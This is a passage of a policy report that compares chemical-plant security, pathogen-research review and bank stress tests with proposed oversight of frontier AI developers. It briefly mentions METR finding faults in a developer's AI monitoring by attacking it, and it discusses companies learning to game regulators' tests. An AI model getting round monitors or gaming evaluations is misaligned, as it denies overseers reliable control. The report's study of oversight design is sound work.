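That is roughly seven to nine years, not counting about 900 plants still waiting for a final tier. The programme had already cost about $442 million.

The forecast was much too pessimistic. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility* (2014) counted 362 approved plans in November 2013, covering about 8% of the regulated plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2014) counted 719 by the following May, which means officials were approving about 60 a month. In April 2015 only about 900 plans remained, and GAO expected these to take 9 to 12 months, as The Washington Times (2015) reported. Better organisation clearly helped, but the department did not record how long the old process took, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

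### What plants told the government

The department didn't trust what owners said about their plants' guards and fences, because owners tended to overstate or understate their weak points. So it left those answers out of the risk score and treated every plant as equally easy to attack. But it still relied on owners to report which chemicals they had and how far a leak could spread.

Those reports could be badly wrong. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported that a release would endanger people up to 0.9 miles away, but GAO's investigators put the distance at 2.4 miles or more, which covers about seven times the area.

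Plants that never sent in a form were a bigger problem. The department asked the states for lists of chemical sites, and California's had more than 46,000 entries, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a specialist blog. The department had processed only about 50,000 forms from the entire country since the programme began. Many of the Californian sites probably held too little of any listed chemical to matter, but staff still had to check them. Only 13 other states had sent similar lists.

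AI regulators should find it easier to identify unknown developers, because frontier training runs are large and few. Detecting a false report about a known company's security would be harder.

### The law that expired

The law authorising CFATS had an end date. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios (2023), and the programme ended that month.

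Industry wanted CFATS restored, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, urged the Senate to pass the extension. 3E, a trade publisher, describes an attempt by Representative Laurel Lee to revive the programme through the annual defence bill, and a U.S. House of Representatives (2024) amendment would have set aside $70 million for it. Congress had still not revived CFATS when GAO published *Chemical Security* in September 2026.

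The operators of about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants now decide for themselves how much security the plants need. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which ran CFATS in the program's later years, offers voluntary help, but its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025, and CISA has stopped most on-site assessments.

Companies told GAO that they missed staff vetting the most. Under CFATS, the government checked about 500,000 people against its terrorist watchlist and found 13 who were on it. This cost roughly $500,000 a year. Companies can't run the check themselves because they don't have access to the list. GAO recommended a voluntary version, but the department refused, citing privacy, legal problems and cost.

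Nobody has measured whether plants have become less secure since CFATS lapsed. CISA officials say the lapse removed important protections, but they have not formally assessed its effects. CFATS inspectors found faults such as unmonitored intrusion alarms. These findings support having inspections, but they don't show that inspections prevented an attack.

### Reviewing research on dangerous pathogens

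Some experiments, known as gain-of-function research, make a virus or bacterium more dangerous in order to study it, for example by helping it spread more easily. The results may help with vaccines, but the altered pathogen could escape, or someone could recreate it from the published method.

Under a 2017 framework, the riskiest pathogen research proposed for federal funding went to a special review panel. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the panel only ever reviewed "a handful of experiments" and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. The number may have been small because few scientists proposed such work. But the funding agencies also decided which projects needed the extra review, so the panel couldn't find projects the agencies had missed.

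The Biden administration's 2024 policy tried to clarify which experiments needed review but left the decision with the funders. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came out in July 2026, nearly eleven months late.

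The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and requires a review of work that might turn out to be dangerous. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. An experiment with one of these outcomes counts as dangerous only if it could also have serious consequences for society.

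For example, a scientist might want to alter a bird flu virus to learn which changes would let it infect mammals. Changing which hosts a virus can infect is one of the seven outcomes, so the scientist has to judge how likely it is and how bad the consequences could be.

- If there is a "substantial risk" of a dangerous result, the government can't fund the work.
- If a dangerous result is merely possible, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the university weigh the risks and benefits. They also have to plan how to change the experiment so that it stays outside the ban. A single federal review body then has about 90 days to advise the funder.
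- If neither applies, the scientist signs a statement saying so, and the proposal avoids the special review unless someone disagrees.

"Possible" here means that experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy doesn't quantify this likelihood or "substantial risk", so two honest scientists could classify the same experiment differently.

### How much rests on the scientist's own answer

In practice, the new reviews start with the scientist's statement, although NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes them as "independent, top-down assessments". A scientist who answers yes faces months of extra work and may lose the project, so scientists have an incentive to answer no whenever the case is arguable.

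The policy requires the university to certify the scientist's statement and the funder to look for risky projects that the scientist missed. If the statement is false, the scientist or the university can lose federal research money for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year.

But 25% is a maximum, and the policy sets no minimum. Suppose scientists wrongly answer no on 20 projects in a year. A random audit of 25% would be expected to include five of them. An audit of 2% would miss all 20 about two-thirds of the time:

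0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

The review body is also less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and its advice doesn't bind them. Biosafety advocates want a reviewer fully outside the funding department, which Reason notes would require an act of Congress.

The policy's largest gap is privately funded research. A company that takes no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to comply, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. Purely computational work is also mostly exempt, even if it produces a design for a new pathogen, but the rules apply once someone proposes to make the pathogen with federal money.

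It is too early to judge the results. Universities have until about mid-January 2027 to set up their committees, and the executive order's suspension of funding for potentially dangerous experiments continues until the new reviews are working.

AI developers answer a similar question when they decide whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold in their own safety plans. A regulator that sees only the models a company has labelled dangerous will miss any dangerous models the company failed to label. It would also need to test some of the unlabelled models, and a minimum testing rate would prevent it from gradually ceasing to do so.

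### RAND's advice on protecting models from theft

Mitch and colleagues compared CFATS with other American security regimes, including those for electricity grids, patient records, payment cards and defence contractors. Their most useful finding for AI is that companies often say they comply when they don't. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own computer security until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Health regulators found widespread failures when they began auditing hospitals and insurers that had been assessing themselves.

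A capable reviewer matters just as much. The federal program for approving cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used services it had not approved. But the study had little data on security itself, so it is better evidence about getting companies to follow rules than about keeping thieves out.

The study offers four systems for frontier developers without choosing among them. It says strict government rules may be necessary if policymakers believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

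| Option | Who has to take part | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards set by law | All developers, with duties that rise with training compute | Government | Heaviest burden on industry |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want government customers | Accredited private assessors and a federal office | Companies can stay out |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Private auditors and an industry committee | Members may agree on weak standards |
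| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Nobody | Uneven protection |

The first option, which the study calls SAFE-AI (separate from the SAFE AI Act in Congress), resembles CFATS. A developer would register its model, get a risk tier, assess the model's weak points and submit a security plan for approval and inspection. Above 10^26 operations, the plan would have to protect the model against foreign states. Between 10^23 and 10^26, the developer would need only baseline protections and a yearly audit. Below 10^23, it could certify itself. Self-certification is a weak check, but it is reasonable if those models are really low-risk.

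Developers would report serious breaches within 72 hours. A company might get 30 days to fix a critical failure, and the regulator could halt training if serious violations continued. With so few frontier developers, the regulator shouldn't face a queue like the one in 2013. But it could still repeat the other early mistake of turning flexible standards into a checklist, especially if it hired reviewers before deciding what a good plan looks like.

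The study also suggests ways agencies could help without a new law, such as sharing intelligence about who is trying to steal models. Government hackers could also test a developer's defences for longer than private firms usually do. CISA's team once spent eight months attacking a single federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

Another suggestion is for developers to submit the names of staff in sensitive jobs to an agency for vetting, and the agency would reply with a pass or a fail. The most likely insider threat is someone working for a foreign intelligence service, so a terrorist watchlist would be the wrong database to check. Full security clearances would exclude the many AI researchers who aren't US citizens, so the study proposes a narrower check for them, which would need new legal authority. Any check could wrongly flag innocent people.

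The chemical programme shows the risk of relying on voluntary help. CISA cut its chemical services when it lost staff, and its parent department declined to offer voluntary vetting even though companies wanted it. AI developers could lose similar help just as easily unless a law requires agencies to provide it.

### Secret plans and accountable reviewers

A chemical plant's security plan would be useful to an attacker, so federal rules restricted it to people who needed to see it and exempted it from public-records requests. Secrecy also made companies more candid. They told GAO that they had discussed weak points openly with officials they had known for years, and that this trust eroded when those officials left.

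The public could still learn a lot about the reviewers. GAO published the number of plants in each tier, the faults in the risk scores and the length of the queue without revealing any plant's defences. This required an auditor outside the department with the right to see its records. Yet Congress became alarmed only after someone leaked the 2011 memo to the press, so the department's routine reports had evidently given it too little information. No one can now repeat the audit properly. When GAO asked for the old inspection data for its 2026 report, CISA no longer had it in a form that auditors could readily use.

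For pathogen research, the review body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out details that would endanger security or reveal business secrets. It must also name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The policy doesn't require it to publish how many "no" answers it audited or how many were wrong, although publishing those numbers would be safe and would show whether scientists' statements can be trusted.

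Mitch and colleagues propose a yearly report on AI security with the companies' names removed. Anonymity works for 3,200 chemical plants, but it works poorly when there are only six AI developers. If readers learned from the report that one of the six had failed to protect its model weights, they would try to guess which one, and the other five would come under suspicion too.

An AI regulator could instead publish how many plans it received, how long it took to review them, how often it demanded changes and how many it rejected. GAO, or another auditor with security clearances, could read the plans and tell Congress whether the regulator had judged them consistently. The White House could allow the same for its voluntary reviews of frontier models while keeping the benchmarks classified.

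## Capital and wind-down plans of large banks

American regulators have reviewed the largest banks' plans since 2011 and have rejected some of them. Several AI bills would create a similar power. Banking also shows how such a system can change over time. Congress raised the size threshold in 2018, and the main regulator gave up part of its power to reject plans. A bank that would have been covered under the old threshold collapsed in 2023.

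The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, set stricter rules for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets, including a requirement to submit two kinds of plan. A capital plan shows how much a bank intends to pay its shareholders and whether it could then get through a deep recession. A resolution plan, or "living will", sets out how the bank could go bankrupt without causing other firms to fail. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, judged the capital plans by itself and the living wills jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and sells or winds up failed banks.

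### The model recession

Capital is money from shareholders and retained profits, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The review in 2014 had four steps:

1. In January the bank submitted its planned dividends and share buybacks, with its own stress tests. One test had to use a recession that the bank had designed around its own weak points.
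2. The Fed put the bank's data through its own models of a severe recession lasting nine quarters, assuming that the bank kept paying shareholders as planned.
3. The bank saw the preliminary result and could reduce its planned payouts.
4. The Fed objected to the plan or let it stand, and published its decision with reasons.

Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $110 billion of capital. It would lose $45 billion in the model recession and plans to pay out $20 billion:

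(110 − 45 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 4.5%

The minimum was 5%, so the bank would fail. If it halved its payouts, it would finish at 5.5% and pass. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs both passed in 2014 after cutting their planned payouts.

### Citigroup's rejection in 2014

The Fed could also reject a plan on qualitative grounds, such as poor assumptions or weak internal controls, even if the bank passed the numerical test. The table shows some outcomes in the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014).

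| Bank | Lowest capital ratio in the model recession | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 5.5% | No objection |
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Objection on qualitative grounds |
| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Objection on qualitative grounds |
| Zions | 4.4% | Objection on the numbers |

Citigroup finished the stress test with a higher capital ratio than JPMorgan, but the Fed still objected to its capital plan. The Fed found that Citigroup couldn't reliably project revenue and losses for important parts of its global business, and that the bank's own recession scenario didn't cover all of its activities. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before. No single problem would have justified an objection, but together they made the Fed doubt the bank's whole planning process.

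Shareholders bore the consequences. Citigroup had asked to buy back $6.4 billion of its shares and raise its quarterly dividend from one cent to five, according to BuzzFeed News' *Federal Reserve Rejects Citi's Buyback And Dividend Plans* (2014). The Fed rejected the plan and held the bank to its existing payouts, which included a $1.2 billion buyback. Citigroup's shares fell more than 5% in after-hours trading. The bank was due to submit a new plan by June, but it and the three other banks that had failed on qualitative grounds asked for more time, and the Fed gave them until January 2015. Citigroup reportedly spent about $180 million on preparations in the second half of 2014, and it passed in March 2015.

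This penalty is well designed because the Fed could use it without stopping the bank from lending and serving customers, and because the people who lost money could put pressure on management. An AI regulator that can only shut a company down or do nothing will probably do nothing in most cases. Judging the planning process also has some appeal for AI, because the numbers are much less reliable than in banking. But "not sufficiently robust" is a loose standard, and banks complained that they couldn't tell in advance what would satisfy it.

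### Five living wills that weren't credible

Under Dodd-Frank, the Fed and the FDIC could act against a living will only if both found that it was "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) records that the two agencies made that finding in April 2016 for Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The faults were specific to each bank. Bank of America, for example, hadn't finished its work to ensure that cash would be available where it was needed during a failure.

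The Federal Reserve and the FDIC disagreed about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Find Resolution Plans of Five U.S. Financial Institutions* (2016). Each agency found fault with one bank that the other was willing to pass, so neither bank received a formal rejection. Requiring two regulators to agree protects a company from one overzealous agency, but it also lets through any plan that only one of them thinks is bad.

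A rejection started a series of escalating steps:

1. The agencies listed the deficiencies, and the bank had until October 2016 to fix them.
2. If it didn't, the agencies could jointly impose higher capital requirements or limit the bank's growth and activities.
3. If the faults remained two years later, they could order the bank to sell parts of its business.

Four of the five banks fixed their plans in time, but Wells Fargo didn't. In December 2016 the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). They would also have capped the size of its non-bank businesses if it had missed another deadline in March 2017, but it submitted an acceptable plan and they lifted the restrictions that April.

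The restrictions lasted about four months and probably cost Wells Fargo, a mostly domestic bank, very little. The Fed was much tougher in 2018, when it capped the bank's total assets for more than seven years because of how the bank had treated customers. The Fed imposed that cap under its ordinary supervisory powers, and it was unrelated to the living will.

### A higher threshold and fewer refusals

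Smaller banks had argued for years that the $50 billion threshold covered firms whose failure would endanger nobody else. Greg Becker, chief executive of one of them, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. In May 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, with support from both parties. The Fed kept discretion over banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 it decided to test most of them only every second year and exempt them from the Dodd-Frank living will.

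The Fed gradually gave up qualitative objections over the same period. It exempted smaller and simpler banks in 2017, and in 2018 it rejected a plan on qualitative grounds for the last time, from Deutsche Bank's American arm. It then phased out these objections for the remaining banks. It argued that large banks' planning had improved so much that ordinary supervision could deal with the remaining weaknesses.

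In 2020 the Federal Reserve also replaced its objections to banks' plans on numerical grounds. The stress test now sets each bank's stress capital buffer, which is the fall in its capital ratio during the model recession plus a year of planned dividends. The minimum buffer is 2.5 percentage points. If the ratio falls by 3 points and the dividends come to half a point, the bank needs a buffer of 3.5 points on top of the basic 4.5%, or 8% in all. A bank that drops below its requirement faces automatic limits on payouts, without an official having to read its plan and reject it.

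### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

SVB had about $212 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Most of its deposits came from technology companies, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. By then, its unrealised losses on one group of bonds were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next morning.

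Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review seven weeks later. He blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to control basic risks. He also found that supervisors hadn't understood how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and hadn't forced it to fix the problems they did find. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. GAO also found that supervisors had seen problems but were slow to escalate them. Barr's most disputed conclusion was that the 2018 law, the Fed's 2019 rules and a shift towards lighter supervision had made all this worse.

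There is a good case that the threshold didn't matter. In the Fed's recession scenarios, interest rates fell, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds, so the bank might well have passed the stress test. Randal Quarles, who preceded Barr and oversaw the 2019 rules, argued that nothing in them stopped supervisors from acting on what they already knew.

SVB passed $50 billion in assets around 2017, but under the new rules its first Fed stress test wasn't due until 2024. Under the old rules, it would also have faced a stricter requirement to hold cash and easily sold assets, and Barr's review estimated that it would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022. Supervisors would have found such a shortfall hard to ignore. Meeting the requirement wouldn't have covered a run of $42 billion in a day, but it might have forced the bank to change course earlier. The higher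 threshold probably contributed to the failure, but less than poor management and hesitant supervisors did.

About three months before it failed, SVB had sent the FDIC a separate resolution plan, which the FDIC requires from large insured banks. The plan didn't produce an orderly sale the weekend of the failure. The government guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, and the FDIC needed more than two weeks to find a buyer.

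### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

Regulators expanded some requirements after SVB failed but have since reversed direction. In November 2025 the Fed made it easier for a large bank to keep its "well managed" rating, which it needs to make acquisitions freely. A bank can now keep the rating with one "deficient" grade out of three, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025). SVB had one such grade in 2022, so it would apparently have counted as well managed. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, says ratings should reflect a bank's overall condition and "not just isolated deficiencies" (RegReport's *Controversial rating framework easing ‘well-managed’ score for large BHCs finalized by Fed* (2025)). Barr, who remains a governor, had objected that the change would bring more risk into the banking system.

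Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that the public should be able to comment on its stress test scenarios. The Fed then proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment, and in February 2026 it froze banks' capital buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), saying that the comment process would cause the tests to stagnate and was already leaving buffers at "outdated levels".

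All 32 banks passed the stress test in June 2026. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2% in the modeled recession, a smaller drop than in recent years (Federal Reserve, 2026). Before dividends are counted, the 1.6-point drop is below the minimum buffer of 2.5 points, so for a bank with an average result, the minimum would probably matter more than the test.

The Fed finalized the changes on 30 September by six votes to one, Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. It will invite comments on scenarios and major model changes every year and, from 2028, average each bank's last two results. The Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Averaging also makes capital buffers slower to reflect new risks. If a bank's projected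 fall in capital rises from 3 points to 5, its buffer will at first reflect only 4.

The FDIC proposed in June to raise the threshold for its own resolution plans from $50 billion to $100 billion, which would exempt 16 of the 48 banks that file them. It cited inflation, which accounts for only part of the increase. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) explains that the proposal would also cut more than half of the required content and stop the FDIC from judging whether a plan is credible.

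Some of this is sensible. FDIC chairman Travis Hill has criticised "lengthy narrative plans" about hypothetical failures, because the FDIC and the buyers decide how to sell a bank once it fails. His agency would instead collect facts it lacked in 2023, such as how the bank's computer systems fit together and when each day's payments close. It has also proposed adjusting insurance charges for banks that can quickly fill an online data room for potential buyers. Unlike a long written plan, this tests whether a bank can do something useful in a crisis.

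The Dodd-Frank living wills continue for now. In September the Fed and FDIC reported on 15 of them and found no formal deficiencies, though they questioned whether American Express's plan would work (Sanneh, 2026, in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*).

### Better banks or better test-takers

Large banks became much stronger in the years when the Fed was rejecting plans. By the Fed's figures, the main capital ratio of the 30 banks in the 2014 review rose from 5.5% in early 2009 to 11.6% less than five years later. Stress tests don't explain all of the increase, because new international capital rules arrived in the same period and 2009 was an unusually low starting point. Individual cases are stronger evidence that the reviews had an effect. Citigroup rebuilt its planning after a public rejection, and all five banks with failed living wills corrected them within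 about a year.

There is also evidence that banks learned to anticipate the Fed's stress tests. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found in 2015 that the Fed's projected losses for each bank were closely correlated from one year to the next, so a bank could largely predict its result. Marcia Cornett and colleagues found in 2020 that tested banks reported better results than untested ones in the quarter on which the test was based, and then lost that advantage. When SVB's own internal tests showed too much risk, the bank changed some of the assumptions and left much of the risk in place.

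Publishing the scenarios early makes this easier. The Fed proposed its 2026 scenarios in October 2025 and tested banks' end-of-December balance sheets, so a bank had about two months to sell whatever would do worst in the test. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, one Fed official acknowledged the danger but thought freezing the buffers reduced it for that year. The new rules change the test's calendar, which would help if the Fed fixes the balance-sheet date before it releases the scenarios.

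The banks' complaint is still fair, because a secret model can cost a company billions of dollars and outsiders can't check it for mistakes. The White House's classified benchmarks for AI models raise the same problem in a more extreme form. A regulator could publish its methods and past tests but withhold the next test until it is too late for companies to prepare for it. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would go further and stop using the tests to set capital requirements. He wants supervisors to use them flexibly to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, which is close to what the Fed did when it rejected Citigroup's plan.

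There is less evidence that living wills work, because none of the largest American banks has failed since banks began writing them. The closest test came in Switzerland in March 2023, when Credit Suisse was collapsing. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for the bank, but they feared that using the plan would set off a wider crisis, so they arranged a takeover by UBS with government support instead. Writing a living will may still make a bank simpler and easier to sell, but officials may be too afraid to use an emergency plan they have approved.

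## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The bills in Congress share a row in this table, as do the published designs, so those two rows give a range.

| Case | Trigger | Document | Reviewer | Timing | Standard | Power to refuse | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House reviews, 2026 | Score on classified tests of hacking ability | None; the company hands over the model | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Classified | None, though Commerce has used export controls | Framework, tests and results |
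| EU AI Act and Code | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Safety framework and model report | AI Office | Framework weeks after notice, report by release | "Acceptable" risk, which the company defines | None in advance; can order changes, fine or recall | Full documents; the public gets some summaries |
| State laws | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Published safety plan | State officials, plus a private auditor in Illinois | Plan once the law applies, report at release | The company's own plan | None | Incident reports and summaries on internal use |
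| Bills in Congress, December 2026 | Frontier models; 10^26 FLOP in the FRONTIER Act | Safety plan and test results | Government evaluators or licensed IVOs | Before internal use (SAFE AI) or release (MONITOR) | Government standards in SAFE AI | Yes | Redacted reports in the July FRONTIER Act |
| Published designs | Mostly 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, some with a spending test | Safety plan, often with risk reports | CAISI, private evaluators, examiners or a commission | From before training to after release | From the company's plan to federal minimums | From none (OpenAI) to a licence (ControlAI) | Usually full reports for reviewers, redacted ones for the public |
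| Nuclear reactors | Any commercial reactor | Safety analysis and security plan | NRC | Before construction and operation | "Adequate protection" | Yes | Security plan |
| Offshore oil, Britain | Any installation | Safety case | HSE and a minister | Before operation, then after material changes | Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Yes | Most of the safety case; leak records are public |
| Aircraft | A new or changed design | Certification plans and safety analyses | FAA and the maker's own delegates | Before passengers fly | Detailed rules and failure rates | Yes | Design data |
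| Chemical plants and pathogen research | Quantity of a chemical; risk of a dangerous result | Security plan; risk-benefit review | Homeland Security; university and federal bodies | While the plant runs; before federal funding | 18 flexible standards; "substantial risk" | Yes, for plans and for funding | Plants' plans; sensitive research details |
| Large banks | $50 billion in assets, later mostly $250 billion | Capital plan and living will | Federal Reserve and FDIC | Regularly, while the bank operates | Capital left after a model recession; "credible" | Yes at first; automatic limits have replaced objections to capital plans | Banks' data and most of the living wills |

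All five older regimes gave the reviewer some power to refuse, at least at first. None of the AI rules in force does.

### One developer under five sets of rules

Alder is an invented Californian software company that earned $2 billion in 2026. On 1 February 2027 it commits to its first frontier model, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the EU's threshold and five times California's. To finish in sixteen weeks it would need about 164,000 of the A100 chips described earlier, all at full speed:

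5 × 10^26 ÷ (1.9 × 10^20 × 16) ≈ 164,000

Training lasts from 1 March to 21 June. Alder's staff then use the model internally until its release in America and Europe on 1 December. Alder has signed the EU's Code but is not one of the six companies in the White House's September commitment. The table shows how the two bills would apply if Congress had passed them and every provision were already in effect.

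| Rules | Before training | Training and internal use | Release | First point at which officials could stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | Notify the Commission by 15 February | Confirm the framework by 15 March; give the AI Office access by 22 March | Model report to the AI Office | Release, or earlier on a disputed reading of the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan by the time training starts | Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of internal risks, about every three months | Publish a model report | Never |
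| White House review | Nothing | Nothing compulsory; Alder can ask whether the model is covered and offer access | Nothing | Never under the review itself; export controls are a separate risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Write a safety framework and obey any limits CAISI has set | Let government evaluators test the model before internal use on 22 June | Meet government standards | Before training, if the run would break CAISI's limits |
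| MONITOR Act | No approval needed | No approval needed | Evaluation by a licensed private organisation, then approval | 1 December, because release needs approval |

The AI Office would have Alder's framework more than eight months before release and could ask questions about it. To order new safeguards during that time, it would have to rely on Article 55's mention of risks from development, and Alder would answer that the Act exempts research before release.

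California could fine Alder for breaking its plan but couldn't hold back the model, and no one else would be required to check on Alder. CSIS notes that SB 53 binds only developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 also put duties on computing providers and auditors. The data centre that rents Alder its chips therefore has no duties under SB 53.

If Alder planned to give the model to a few banks on 1 November, government testers could start on 2 October under the White House process, after more than three months of internal use. Commerce could also send Alder a letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline. That letter was aimed at foreign nationals, so a similar one might restrict Alder's own foreign engineers before release, though nobody has tested this.

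The two bills differ mainly over the five months of internal use. MONITOR's approval rule would not cover that period. Its sponsor, Schiff, wrote in September that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising suggestions, and monitors might notice problems that approval at release would miss. SAFE AI would require the model to be tested before internal use. However, Hashim and colleagues describe the commerce secretary's ordinary blocking power as applying to release, so keeping a model that failed in June out of internal use might take an emergency order. Those orders are reserved for "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

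SAFE AI's 18-month delay would let Alder release its model before most of the duties applied, even if the bill became law on the day training began.

If Alder had no revenue, it would escape California's duty to publish a plan, but the lowest tier of the July FRONTIER Act would still cover it. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, duties in that tier start on the day a developer crosses the compute threshold, not at the end of its financial year. Splitting training into stages wouldn't keep Alder below the threshold. Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts both the main run and later reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does, so a main run of 9 × 10^25 followed by 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning comes to 1.1 × 10^26.

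### Does review need a power to refuse?

Banking gives the best evidence that a regulator's power to reject plans leads companies to improve them. Citigroup rebuilt its planning after the Fed publicly rejected its capital plan. By 1995, HSE had not issued a final refusal of any offshore safety case, but companies couldn't operate without its acceptance, and its objections led to real improvements. California had no such power over AI developers, and it turned to general business law after the Hugging Face intrusion.

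Several cases don't fit this pattern. Regulators approved BP's oil spill plan even though it listed walruses, which don't live in the Gulf of Mexico, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Both reviewers could have refused, but they missed the problems that would have justified it. Since 2020, the Fed has automatically limited payouts by weak banks, without any official rejecting a plan. The White House's reviews include no power to refuse, yet the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 within days.

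A power to refuse probably has most of its effect before anyone uses it, by making companies take the reviewer's questions seriously. It achieves little if those questions are poor. This fits what Mitch and colleagues found in seven American security regimes. They identify four things a regime needs: a capable institution, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. Companies complied less where one of these was weak. The EU can fine a developer and recall a model but can't refuse one in advance, so it will be a useful test, though four months of enforcement is too short to judge.

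### Reviewers that also promote the industry

America's Atomic Energy Commission and Britain's Department of Energy both promoted the industries they regulated. The Minerals Management Service, which reviewed BP's plan, collected revenue from drilling. In all three cases the government eventually separated regulation from the other role, and in two of them it did so after a disaster.

Separation didn't prevent later failures, though. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been independent for four years when Three Mile Island melted down. Congress took the promotion of aviation out of the FAA's mission in 1996, two decades before the agency certified the 737 MAX. Separation removes one reason for leniency, but a regulator can still depend on the company for expertise or face pressure to finish on time.

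All three December bills would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and the EU's AI Office also has the job of encouraging AI development in Europe. Belfield would deliberately have one international agency promote research and share its benefits while also monitoring safeguards. The argument for combining these roles is decent at the international level, because governments have to choose to join and the benefits give them a reason. It applies less well to a national regulator, whose authority doesn't depend on companies' consent.

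### Experts on the reviewer's own staff

The best-supported pattern is that reviewers need enough staff and expertise of their own. The FAA office overseeing Boeing was far smaller than Boeing's own delegation unit, and the Minerals Management Service had too few inspectors for its thousands of offshore facilities. Early reviewers of chemical plants' security plans resorted to a checklist. The Fed, by contrast, ran its own recession models and could challenge the banks' models.

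But experts need managers who will listen to them. FAA managers overruled their own specialists on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had found many of its problems but were slow to force changes. In the Nimrod case, the independent adviser had the necessary expertise but approved the work without reading the manufacturer's reports.

There are few AI developers to review, so staffing is a smaller problem than it was for chemical plants. This is one of Khan's reasons for preferring government examiners. Those examiners would still have to be skilled enough to disagree with the laboratories.

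### Inspection after approval

Companies' actual practices often fall short of their approved plans. Mock attacks in the 1990s exposed weaknesses at many American nuclear plants with approved security plans. HSE still rates many offshore maintenance systems poorly years after accepting the safety cases. METR found faults in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it.

Piper Alpha is an exception, because a government inspector visited shortly before the fire and missed the platform's failing permit system. At Boeing, an inspector at the end of the production line couldn't have seen the missing bolts behind a cabin panel. Inspectors can catch only problems they can see and know to look for, so one who tested an AI developer's models but never watched staff supervise them could miss another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

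No AI rule in force puts permanent government inspectors inside a developer. In its September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". SAFE AI, with its embedded evaluators, is the clearest attempt to change that.

### Thresholds that keep up

The evidence that outdated thresholds cause failures is weaker than the evidence for the other four patterns. Reactors, British oil platforms and airliners need approval whatever their size, so those cases can't show whether an outdated threshold causes failures. The main historical case is Silicon Valley Bank, where raising the asset threshold probably contributed to the failure but mattered less than bad management.

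In AI, people disagree about whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. Belfield wants it to rise so that it covers only a small number of frontier systems. He puts GPT-2's training compute at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4's at 2 × 10^25, a 10,000-fold increase, and thinks another increase of that size, to 2 × 10^29, is possible by 2030. The largest run would then use 400 times as much compute as Alder's. If the threshold had risen in step, it would exempt a model identical to Alder's, even though that model would be as capable as it was in 2027.

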